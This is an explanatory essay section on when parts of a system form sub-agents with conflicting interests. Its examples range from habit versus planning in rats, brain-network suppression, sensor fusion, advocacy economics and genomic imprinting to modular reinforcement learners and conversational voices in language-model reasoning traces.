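Parts with the same goal and the same experience may still disagree if they use different methods. *The false duality of habitual versus goal-directed behavior*, by Maskara and Varella, describes an example from experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food. After moderate training, a rat presses less once it is full, but after extensive training it tends to keep pressing. Summarising a 2020 review by the Princeton researchers Nicole Drummond and Yael Niv, Maskara and Varella attribute the difference to two decision-making systems.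 The habit system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each outcome. The planning system uses a model of the world to predict what an action would lead to.

For example, suppose food is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0 to a full one, and the effort of pressing the lever subtracts 0.2. After long training, the stored value of pressing is close to 1, so the habit system favours pressing even when the rat is full. The planning system favours stopping because it predicts that pressing will bring food the rat doesn't want. If each press that brings unwanted food lowers the stored value by 10%, it falls below 0.2 after 16 presses, and both systems then favour stopping. The two systems were estimating the same quantity, but the habit system was slower to register the change.

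Drummond and Niv suggest that the brain relies on whichever system's predictions are more certain. In the middle of a chess game, a planner has to look through many uncertain moves, so experienced players use stored judgements, such as the value of controlling the centre. Near the end, fewer moves are possible, and players report working through the relevant sequences. The systems can also help each other, since stored values let a planner skip obviously bad moves.

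Spurrett likewise treats habit and planning as a division of labour. Planning is slow and demanding, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents errors that the habit system would make. Sometimes the animal starts planning too late to stop an inappropriate habit, and its behaviour looks inconsistent even though no part of it wanted the inappropriate action. Spurrett contrasts this with a model by the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in which a "planner" and a "doer" care about different stretches of time. Someone who snacks out of habit and someone whose doer values only the present may behave the same way, but learning about the snack's long-term effects would give only the first person's systems a reason to agree.

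### Suppression between brain regions

Neuroscientists often use "competition" for a still simpler relation, in which more activity in one brain region means less in another. Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, tested whether models of whole brains need such relations. In their models, each region is a simple oscillator, and the links between regions follow the known anatomy of the species. A fitting procedure adjusted the strength of each link to make the simulated activity resemble brain scans. In one version, the cooperative-only model, every link had to be positive, so that activity in one region raised activity in the other. In the second version, links could also be negative.

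The table gives the results. The match is the correlation between the real and simulated patterns, where a pattern shows which regions' activity rises and falls together. For the memory score, Luppi and colleagues wired an artificial neural network with the fitted links and measured how well it could reproduce a random signal after a delay.

| | Humans | Macaques | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 100 | 19 (from 10 animals) | 10 |
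| Negative links, when allowed | 25% | 38% | 28% |
| Match to group average, cooperative-only | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Match to group average, negative links allowed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Mean match to single scans, cooperative-only | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mean match to single scans, negative links allowed | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Memory score, cooperative-only | 4.27 | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Memory score, negative links allowed | 4.35 | 4.63 | 4.45 |

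The better match does not seem to come from the procedure's extra freedom alone. When Luppi and colleagues gave the cooperative-only model about twice as many adjustable links as its rival, it still matched the scans less well. They also generated artificial data from a network with no negative links. About 30% of the correlations between regions in these data were still negative, but the procedure recovered a network without negative links even though it allowed them. The evidence on memory is weaker, because the gain for the human networks was only about 2%, and in macaques a cooperative-only network with more links did better than the network with negative ones.

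Luppi and colleagues think that negative links stabilise the brain. With only positive links, active regions keep raising one another's activity, and the simulated brain sometimes comes close to total synchrony. Suppression can also enlarge the difference between two signals. Suppose two units receive inputs of 10 and 8, and each unit's activity is its input minus half of the other's activity. Their activities settle at 8 and 4. The gap of 2 between the inputs has become a gap of 4 between the activities, which makes it easier for later stages to pick out the stronger input. The weaker unit is less active than it would have been alone, but this is a loss for the unit only if it has an interest in being active.

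The models do not give any region such a stake. The negative sign represents one region's net effect on another, and Luppi and colleagues do not equate it with inhibition by nerve cells, since delays in conduction or changes in blood flow could produce the same pattern in a scan. Two programs can compete for a processor while they work on the same calculation, so competition does not imply a conflict of interest. This applies to Luppi's remark, in a summary published by the University of Oxford, that the experience of focusing attention shows that brain systems must compete for limited resources. Spurrett says parts are in real conflict only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole does or how it allocates its resources. To find such preferences, researchers would have to change the effects of a region's activity and see whether the region adapts. They cannot do this with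 a model fitted to existing scans.

### Parts with a permanent bias

In some systems, a part is consistently biased in one direction because the bias helps the whole. The engineer John Tsitsiklis studied groups of sensors that each send a short message to a "fusion center", which makes the final decision. In *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (1987), he notes that it is sometimes better for identical sensors with a common objective to follow different rules.

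One reason is that errors may cost more when they coincide. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, gives a cost function for two sensors that each name one of two possibilities. The cost is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and some number *k* greater than 2 if both are wrong. To see what this does, suppose each sensor independently makes one of three observations, with these probabilities:

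| True side | Looks left | Unclear | Looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each sensor must report left or right even when its observation is unclear. If the two sides are equally likely and each sensor reports left whenever its observation is unclear, exactly one is wrong with probability 0.34 and both are wrong with probability 0.13. If one sensor defaults to left and the other to right, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.05. With *k* = 4, the average loss is 0.34 + 4 × 0.13 = 0.86 for sensors with the same default and 0.50 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.70 for sensors with opposite defaults. The average number of errors is 0.6 in both cases, but both sensors are wrong less often when their defaults are opposite.

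Pooling the evidence would not always end this opposition. If both observations are unclear, the sensors should name different sides even after sharing them. Naming different sides guarantees one error, with a penalty of 1, while naming the same side gives an even chance of two errors, with an average penalty of 2.

Lasting differences can also be useful in large groups. In another of Tsitsiklis's examples, there are three equally likely possibilities, and each sensor usually observes the true one but can send only a yes or a no. A sensor that reports whether it observed possibility 1 does not help distinguish 2 from 3. If every sensor used that rule, the fusion center would be wrong at least a third of the time, no matter how many sensors there were. Tsitsiklis shows that the best arrangement for a very large group assigns a third of the sensors to each possibility, and the probability of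 error then falls toward zero as the group grows. With only two possibilities and yes-or-no messages, however, a very large group loses essentially nothing if all its sensors use the same threshold.

An observer who saw only the left-leaning sensor might describe it as caring slightly more about catching objects on the left than on the right. That as-if utility would fit its behaviour, and the opposite one would fit its partner's. But if *k* fell to 1.5, it would be better for both sensors to lean the same way. Like the thermostat on the rewired heater, they would not adjust, and would keep leaning in opposite directions until a designer reset one of them. Neither sensor does anything besides leaning to get its side named. A sensor would be a much better candidate for a sub-agent if it learned to report unclear observations as clear ones whenever the fusion center began to discount its messages.

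## Conflict that the task or the selection process specifies

A criminal court has a single purpose, to find the truth. But the legal system requires the prosecutor to make the case against the defendant and the defence lawyer to defend the client. Their conflict is specified because it comes with these roles, and it exists before either lawyer has opened the file.

One test for whether a conflict is specified is whether the process that made the system shaped every part only through that part's effect on one common quantity. If it did not, the parts had different targets from the start, and any conflict between those targets was specified rather than emergent. The test depends on what shaped each part, not on why someone chose the arrangement. For example, legislators may have set up adversarial trials purely to get accurate verdicts, but the conflict between opposing lawyers is still specified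 because lawyers build their careers by winning.

Parts can also fail this test without being in conflict. If a hotel pays two cleaners for separate floors, they have different targets but no conflict of interest unless they need the same equipment.

### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce realistic data, such as photographs of faces. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. One network, the *generator*, turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The other, the *discriminator*, receives either a real photograph *x* or a generated image and outputs *D*, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts each network to lower its own loss:

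Discriminator's loss = −E[ln *D*(*x*)] − E[ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Generator's loss = E[ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

E stands for an average over many images. The last term of the discriminator's loss is the generator's loss with the sign reversed, so any change to the fake images that lowers one loss raises the other by the same amount. Suppose the discriminator gives real photographs a 0.9 probability of being real and fakes a probability of 0.1. Its loss is 0.21 and the generator's is −0.11. If the fakes improve until the discriminator gives them 0.5, its loss rises to 0.80 and the generator's falls to −0.69. Developers often train the generator to lower −E[ln *D*(*G*(*z*))] instead, because it then learns faster while its images are still poor. With this loss, a change to the fakes no longer shifts the two losses by equal amounts, but the generator is still trained to raise *D*(*G*(*z*)) and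 the discriminator to lower it.

The developer wants a generator whose images have the same distribution as the real ones. Against such a generator, the best possible discriminator answers 0.5 every time, for a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. An optimal discriminator would have a lower loss against any other generator. Training therefore succeeds when the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones. The developer usually then discards the discriminator and keeps the generator.

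The test must require that the process push every part to change the common quantity in the same direction. The original losses for the two networks can be written as one score, but the discriminator raises it and the generator lowers it. Without the same-direction requirement, two chess players would also count as having a common objective, because one score describes the result for both.

### Paying two partisans instead of one neutral investigator

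An engineer building an adversarial network needs an opponent to generate a training signal. The economics paper *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason why someone with a single aim might want conflict among subordinates. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends that paper's model.

Suppose a town council can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. There may be evidence for widening, for closing, for both or for neither. The council acts if it sees evidence for only one of the changes, and otherwise leaves the road alone. Looking into either change takes an investigator 1 unit of effort and turns up evidence with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The council wants both investigated, but it cannot contract to pay for effort or evidence, because a court could verify neither. It can only make pay depend on its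 final decision.

A neutral investigator who got a fixed wage would do no work, so the council offers a payment of 6 if the road changes in either direction. The investigator then has these options:

| Sides investigated | Chance that the road changes | Expected pay | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.30 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.42 | 2.52 | 2 | 0.52 |

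The investigator looks into only one side. A second investigation would raise the chance of a change by just 0.12, because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels what the first one found, and the investigator gains no more from two conflicting findings than from none. The council would have to offer at least 1/0.12 ≈ 8.33 to get both sides investigated, and it would then pay 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. If each investigation found evidence half the time or more, no payment would be enough, because looking into the second side would not make a change any more likely.

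Suppose the council hires two partisans and pays one only if it widens the road and the other only if it closes the road. If both investigate, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and neither can win without evidence. A payment of 1/0.21 ≈ 4.76 is just enough to make each partisan investigate. The council pays 2 on average and gets the same evidence. In general, if an investigation costs *K* and finds evidence with probability *x*, the payment must be at least *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)] for the neutral investigator and *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] for each partisan.

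The partisans have a conflict of interest because no decision pays both of them. The council created this conflict by writing the contracts, and it can change a partisan's goal by writing a different one. Beniers and colleagues give a reason to do so. If the partisans search over two rounds and one finds evidence in the first, the other can no longer win and has no reason to continue unless the council also pays for leaving the road alone. The council would then be paying the partisans more than enough to compensate them for their effort. It can avoid this by having them search one after the other. If the first has found evidence, the second gets 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 if the road stays as it is. If not, the second gets the same amount for winning. Beniers and colleagues compare this to how most European governments prepare a budget, where the spending ministries first argue for more money and the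 finance ministry then looks for cuts. However, searching in turn either takes longer or collects less evidence.

In *Information Acquisition* (2011), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson lists other drawbacks. Partisans may suppress evidence that hurts their side, distort or fabricate evidence that helps it, or do more research than the decision is worth. Sometimes they do no research at all. Suppose a legislature will adopt either of two new policies only if two separate pieces of evidence both support it. A neutral investigator might look for both pieces. But if two rival advocates are each responsible for one piece, neither can win without the other's help, and each knows the other has no reason to give it.

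Stephenson also describes how a single investigator whose aims differ from the decision-maker's can be more useful than one who shares them. An agency and a legislature may agree that a chemical should be banned if it causes cancer and left alone if it does not, but when the evidence is inconclusive, the agency would ban it and the legislature would not. If the legislature makes the final decision, the agency has to find evidence to get a ban, whereas an agency that agreed with the legislature about inconclusive cases could accept having no ban. This works only if evidence reduces the disagreement. In another of Stephenson's examples, the agency always wants rules ten points stricter than the legislature does, and legislative review lowers the agency's gain from research from 25 points to 16.

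All these results depend on the investigators preferring not to work and on the principal, who hires them, being unable to verify their work. If the council could pay for effort directly, a neutral investigator would do as well as two partisans. A circuit in a brain isn't paid and gains nothing by stopping early. Its energy use burdens the whole animal, and natural selection already acts on that burden. So *Advocates* shows that a principal with one aim can benefit from conflict among people who already have their own interests, but it does not explain how parts without such interests would come to have them.

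### One learner for each bodily need

Designers of programs that learn from rewards can give different parts different rewards. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated animal that has to keep four internal levels, such as its water and blood sugar, near a set point of 5. The animal moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner, and it can see only the nine squares around it. Each level starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 with every step, unless the animal is somewhere with enough of the matching resource.

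Dulberg and colleagues compared two programs with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. The monolithic program received a single reward, equal to the fall in its total drive:

*D* = √[(5 − *h*₁)⁴ + (5 − *h*₂)⁴ + (5 − *h*₃)⁴ + (5 − *h*₄)⁴]

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the four levels. The modular program contained four learners. All of them received the same information, but each had its own reward, the fall in (5 − *hᵢ*)² for its own level. Each learner estimated how much future reward every possible move would bring it, and the program added up the four estimates for each move and usually made the move with the highest total. If the food learner's estimates were 3 for north and 1 for east, and the water learner's were 0 and 2.5, the program would go east by 3.5 to 3 (leaving out the other two learners).

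The training setup specifies this conflict, because it trains the food learner only on food. The conflict is fairly mild, though. The animal cannot be in two corners at once, but a ten-step walk lowers each level by only 0.04, so once the levels are high, the learners conflict mainly over which corner to visit next.

Programs like these usually need a period of random moves at the start of training to discover what their surroundings contain. The monolithic program did better the longer this period lasted, up to the maximum of 10,000 steps. The modular program matched or beat the best monolithic ones with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the conflict itself makes the program explore. When the water learner prevails, the program goes to places the food learner would not have chosen, and the food learner learns about them.

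To test how the programs handled a fault, they also fixed one of the levels at 20 halfway through a 30,000-step run. The modular program kept regulating the other three, while the monolithic program's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

This may be due more to the formula for *D* than to conflict. A level of 20 is 15 away from the set point, and 15⁴ = 50,625. With that number in the sum, bringing another level from 4 to 5 lowers *D* only from about 225.002 to 225, a reward of roughly 0.002. The same improvement would earn a reward of 1 if the other levels were all at 5, and in the modular program it still earns the corresponding learner a reward of 1. More generally, the modular program's four rewards do not add up to the monolithic program's reward, so the two programs differ in objective as well as organisation. A fairer comparison would give the monolithic program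 the sum of the four separate rewards.

The same researchers published a fuller version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). In its simulations, too, modular programs explored without outside prompting and coped better with changing environments, and they continued to perform well as the number of needs grew. The article attributes the last two results to the exploration and to more efficient representations. It suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

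Later models learn about different rewards separately, but their components are not necessarily rivals. *Reward Bases* describes a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines them when it acts. Suppose one component predicts how much food a place will provide and another predicts how much water, and the animal weights each prediction by how hungry or thirsty it is. The food component succeeds if its prediction is right, even if the animal then goes to drink. Dulberg's learners are better candidates for sub-agents, since any one of them would steer the animal toward its own resource if the others were disconnected.

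*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes a program that looks similar to Dulberg's but passes the test that Dulberg's fails. The program moves through a simulated world with food, obstacles and a predator. Four controllers, labelled "approach", "avoid", "explore" and "stabilize", each propose a movement and a priority for it, and the program averages the proposals with weights that depend on the priorities. But all four controllers share a single reward, which adds 10 for reaching food, subtracts 25 at every step on which the predator is too close, and includes smaller penalties for collisions and delay. The "avoid" controller earns nothing extra for avoiding. Training also includes a term that favours concentrating the weight on one controller at a time, but this term applies to the program as a whole and does not set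 the controllers against one another.

Over six training runs, this program averaged −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a conventional network with a memory and −4,728 for one without. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 964 for the modular program. By the end of training, a single controller typically had about 99% of the weight. Staples notes that this does not guarantee good switching between controllers, and proposes rewarding different controllers for taking control in different circumstances. That change would introduce separate targets. Nobody specified a conflict between approaching and avoiding in the current program, and its score is not evidence that one emerged.

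### Genes with different stakes in the same relatives

The best-known natural case of specified conflict is the genome. Most genes in a mammal come in two copies, one from each parent, and the body uses both equally. For a small minority, a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from, because of *genomic imprinting*. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that make particular genes more or less active in the offspring, and the offspring resets the marks when it makes its own eggs or sperm. Spurrett cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 imprinted genes in humans.

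Imprinting is puzzling because silencing one copy of a gene leaves the animal without a backup if the other copy is defective. The leading explanation is the *kinship theory*. A gene spreads if it increases the number of its copies in the next generation, including copies in relatives. Biologists say that a gene "favours" an act that would have this effect. Genes from an animal's mother and genes from its father can therefore favour different acts toward relatives on only one side of the family.

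Haig illustrated this with a character called Bob and his half-sister, Maddy, who have the same mother but different fathers. Suppose Bob can do something that lowers his own reproductive success by 1 unit and raises Maddy's by 3.

| Gene in Bob | Chance that Maddy also inherited it | Expected benefit | Cost | Favours helping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From his mother | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| From his father | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
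| Acts the same whichever parent it came from | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | No |

If the cost is *C* and the benefit *B*, genes from Bob's mother favour helping whenever *B* > 2*C*, while genes from his father never do. A gene without an imprint behaves the same way whichever parent it came from, so its chance of being in Maddy is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, and it favours helping only if *B* > 4*C*. For a half-brother by the same father, the roles of the maternal and paternal genes are reversed.

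This example shows how the test applies to genes. If no gene's activity depended on which parent it came from, selection would favour the same rule for helping Maddy in all the genes discussed here. It would act on each gene according to the same quantity, the success of Bob and his relatives, weighted by their relatedness to Bob across his whole genome. Imprinting allows selection to act on some genes according to their effects on the mother's relatives and on others according to their effects on the father's.

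The opposed growth genes in mice, Igf2 from the father and Igf2r from the mother, fit this pattern closely. Spurrett quotes the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, who say the two genes' effects cancel out exactly as one should expect if evenly matched maternal and paternal genes are in conflict. But in primates both copies of Igf2r are active, and some imprinted genes still have no plausible explanation based on kinship.

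Genes can also have different interests because some bias reproduction in their own favor. Trivers's *Genetic conflict within the individual* describes the t-haplotype, a variant of chromosome 17 in mice that disables sperm carrying the ordinary version, so a male with one copy of each passes the variant to about 90% of his offspring instead of half. Selection would normally eliminate a gene that raises the survival of males by 10% and lowers that of females by 15%. But if the gene is on the t-haplotype, its advantage in males counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much, or about 18%. This exceeds the 15% disadvantage in females, so the gene can spread even though it harms mice on average.

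### From the genome to the mind

Several biologists have suggested that conflict among genes produces conflict in the mind. According to Spurrett, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton wrote in 1987 that people are not consistent wholes, even in principle, and that this might comfort them somewhat when they face agonising decisions. Trivers writes that people "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Haig suggested that the old opposition between reason and passion might roughly correspond to parts of the brain in which maternal and paternal genes have different amounts of influence.

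There is some evidence for a connection. Many imprinted genes are active in the brain, and behaviour gives genes a way to affect relatives long after birth. Imprinted genes seem to affect how mothers care for their young and how infants suckle. In Prader–Willi syndrome, some maternal genes have too much influence relative to paternal ones, and infants suck weakly, cry feebly and sleep a great deal, though they overeat after weaning. In Angelman syndrome the imbalance is reversed, and infants are hyperactive and wake often. The symptoms in infancy look like asking too little of the mother in Prader–Willi syndrome and too much in Angelman syndrome, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

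Haig's idea about reason and passion drew on experiments with mouse embryos that contained extra cells with only maternal or only paternal genes. Embryos with extra maternal cells grew smaller bodies but larger brains, and embryos with extra paternal cells did the opposite. The maternal cells were common in the cortex, and the paternal cells in the hypothalamus, a region involved in drives such as hunger. The kinship theory predicts the body sizes, but Haig wrote that too little was known about the brain results for anything but "wild speculations".

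Spurrett accepts that the genes are in conflict but denies that this makes behaviour inconsistent. Suppose two hours of crying a day would best serve an infant's genome as a whole. Paternal genes favour more crying, because it gets more from the mother, and maternal genes favour less. If the result is two and a half hours, the infant cries more than is best for its genome, but it still has one definite tendency to cry, just as a mouse has one definite size even when its growth genes conflict. Haig had argued that people need not evolve a consistent set of biases if their genes are in conflict. Spurrett replies that a person's dispositions can fail to serve a single set of genetic interests and still be consistent with one another.

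Even consistent behaviour could come from sub-agents in conflict, so Spurrett also asks whether genes could build such sub-agents. Suppose an animal makes decisions with a single system that weighs its options. Imprinted genes could add a preference to this system, remove one, or make one stronger or weaker. They might waste energy by undoing one another's work, as Igf2 and Igf2r do. But the animal would still have one system with one set of preferences, so a conflict between genes over how to build a decision-maker does not have to continue inside it.

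Imprinting changes how active a gene is, and Spurrett also thinks it highly implausible that such changes would build a new functional organ to represent one parent's genes. They could more easily change the balance between systems that already exist for other reasons. If a larger hypothalamus makes an animal act in ways that benefit paternal genes, those genes might evolve to enlarge it, while maternal genes might evolve to enlarge the cortex. Spurrett calls the two regions "proxies" for the genes' interests, meaning that they can stand for those interests as one number stands for another in a calculation, not that they act on the genes' behalf.

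Spurrett considers this hypothesis reasonable but untested. If it is true, the size of the hypothalamus reflects a conflict among genes, but a larger hypothalamus is no more of a sub-agent than a smaller one. If the hypothalamus and the cortex have opposed utilities, they must have had them before imprinted genes began to shift the balance between them.

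## Simulated conflict, where one system produces both sides

In a real trial, the opposing lawyers' careers depend on the verdict. If a novelist invents the trial, neither lawyer has a career outside the book, and their conflict is only simulated. To recognise a simulated conflict, it helps to ask who gains if one side wins, and whether either side can do anything that the process producing it does not determine.

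### A novelist, a chess program and a debate prompt

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a short story that a language model completed. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. If a novelist had written this story, the novelist would have written both characters with the single aim of telling a good story, and David could do only what the novelist wrote. When novelists say that a character refused to follow the plot, they are describing their own judgement that the planned action would be out of character.

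A chess program that plays both colours with one set of weights is a harder case. Suppose it gives higher scores to positions that are better for White. On White's turn it looks for the highest score it can reach, and on Black's turn for the lowest. If one of White's moves lets Black choose between +3 and −1, and another lets Black choose between +1 and 0, Black would choose −1 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the program plays the second move for White.

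When a program plays a game against itself, White and Black are strictly opposed, and nobody decides in advance which will win. We can also predict White's moves, even in new positions, by assuming that White is trying to win. But White is a role rather than a part of the program, because no component works only for White. Neither colour gains by winning, even if the developer trains the program on the finished game. The moves of both colours change the same weights, which then play both colours in the next game.

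A language model also plays both roles when a user tells it to write a debate. It writes one word at a time, and each word depends on all the text so far, including what both speakers have said. A prompt can describe a stake in winning. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes instructions that assign a debater one statement, forbid conceding it and make winning "the primary objective". But losing has no effect on the model unless someone trains it on the judge's verdict. Even then, the training would reward persuasive speeches for either side, and the same weights would argue the opposite case if the user swapped the names.

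### Societies of thought

In these three cases, someone asked for two sides. Simulated conflict can also emerge when no one asks for it, and the main evidence comes from *reasoning models*. These are language models that write out a long trace of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason better because their traces simulate a conversation among different perspectives.

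They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. The table compares each reasoning model with an ordinary model built from the same base. It gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that showed each behaviour more than once, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

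| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The difference of 1.2 points in conflict is not statistically significant. On this measure, only one of the two reasoning models showed significantly more conflict than its ordinary counterpart, although the paper's abstract attributes broader conflict to both. DeepSeek-R1 did score 16.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on a separate category that combines disagreement, antagonism and tension.

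To identify the voices, the judge estimated how many perspectives a trace contained and assigned every passage to one of them. It also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed commentary posted on LessWrong, estimates from one of the charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and ordinary models 1.4. In a chemistry problem, the judge found one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's trace and five in DeepSeek-R1's, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions.

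Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check does not show whether the judge can recognise one person thinking aloud.

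The judge's instructions listed words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with any shift from calculating to checking. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill and then checks the total could therefore count as two voices. The judge also counted conflicts within a single voice. In the chemistry trace, it found five conflicts in one passage that it had assigned to only one of the five perspectives.

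### Steering and training

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning. They used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into 32,768 features. One of these features is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise, mostly in conversations. The researchers raised or lowered this feature's activity while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it can do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

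The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles with the feature unchanged, 54.8% with it raised and 23.8% with it lowered. Raising the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours and made the model check its results more often. The gain in accuracy was partly specific to conversation, since raising randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 points more than raising other random features.

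The experiment shows that this feature affects accuracy, but not that a second voice causes the effect. In one of the paper's examples, the model without steering makes one attempt, using numbers that were not in the puzzle. With the feature raised, it tries many combinations and eventually finds that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Trying more combinations would help a single reasoner just as much. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* also points out that an unknown internal process could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

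The training experiment is more relevant to emergence. Kim and colleagues took a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on Countdown for 250 steps. The reward was

*R* = 0.9 × (1 if the answer is correct) + 0.1 × (1 if the format is correct)

This formula does not reward conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and both question-answering and conflict between perspectives became more frequent. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased. The judge found one voice in a sample trace at step 40 and two at step 120. One was a calculator that tried sums, and the other was an evaluator that commented on the failures and used the word "we".

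The evaluator in that sample was not much help. The model was trying to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. Its eight attempts contain only four different sums, because it tried 56 + 44 + 3 − 66 and 66 + 56 + 44 − 3 three times each, with the terms in a different order each time. It also gave two different results for the second sum. The evaluator flagged neither the repetition nor the inconsistent results, and suggested that the puzzle might be impossible.

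Kim and colleagues also taught models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same puzzles, then trained them for accuracy. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that started with dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one that started with monologues, though the two eventually converged. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped models learn faster when the later task was identifying political misinformation.

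*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* treats the comparison with monologues as perhaps the strongest evidence that dialogue itself helps. But in the paper's sample texts, the dialogue includes a mistake and its correction, while the monologue goes straight to the solution, so the dialogues may have taught the models to recover from mistakes. A fairer comparison would use monologues in which one speaker makes and corrects the same mistakes.

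### A search procedure or the beginnings of sub-agents

One reading of these results is that the model has learned to search for an answer by writing out an argument. A language model cannot erase a mistake it has already written. But in human writing, "Wait, that can't be right" usually comes before a correction, so a model that writes those words is then more likely to write a correction. If corrections lead to more right answers, rewarding accuracy will strengthen the habit. This reading also fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1's traces were more conversational on harder problems, where a first attempt is more likely to fail.

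The other reading is that the voices are the beginnings of separate sub-agents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom also worked on the original experiments, come closer to this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems, and that computers are acquiring social intelligence rather than abstract reasoning. In the original paper's statistical model, however, social behaviours account for only about a fifth of the advantage. The paper also leaves open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

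Some evidence suggests that more than the wording changes. When Kim and colleagues raised the surprise feature, about 316 more personality-related features became active in a typical trace, even after they adjusted for its length. But they used a language model to decide which features were related to personality, and more varied writing would probably activate more varied features whether one agent or several did the reasoning.

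The sub-agent reading also needs an explanation of how the voices could acquire different goals. The reward for a correct answer strengthens the whole trace that led to it, including the proposals and the objections, so no voice is rewarded for defeating another. The same was true of the "approach" and "avoid" controllers in Staples's program. A checker could still develop a utility of its own, such as finding as many faults as possible, but neither the steering nor the training experiment tested for one. Such a checker would keep objecting even when its objections lowered accuracy, and would look for other ways to object if someone suppressed its usual words.

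In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in four other models. They used a 2025 method for finding *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. They made one for each of eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer, solver and verifier. They then tracked how strongly each vector was active as the model worked on multiple-choice questions.

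The vectors for the eight roles spanned the equivalent of only two to four independent directions, so the roles did not behave much like separate characters. The solver and the verifier, which one might expect to argue, lay close to a single line. The measure does not distinguish between pointing the same way and opposite ways along that line. The roles' activity predicted whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than randomly chosen directions did.

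Herrmann and colleagues also strengthened or weakened particular roles at particular points in the trace. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.1% in one model, from 62.3% to 64.5% in another and from 44.4% to 48.8% in a third, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. They say that their term "polylogue" does not imply discrete agents or voices. Their results weaken the case for separate sub-agents but do not rule them out, since the directions they extracted may not be the ones that matter.

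### Characters who disagree

Some researchers think a language model always works somewhat like the novelist. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is an early statement of this view. It distinguishes the *simulator*, which is the model together with the procedure that picks each word, from the *simulacra*, which are the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but it depends entirely on the simulator, which has no goals.

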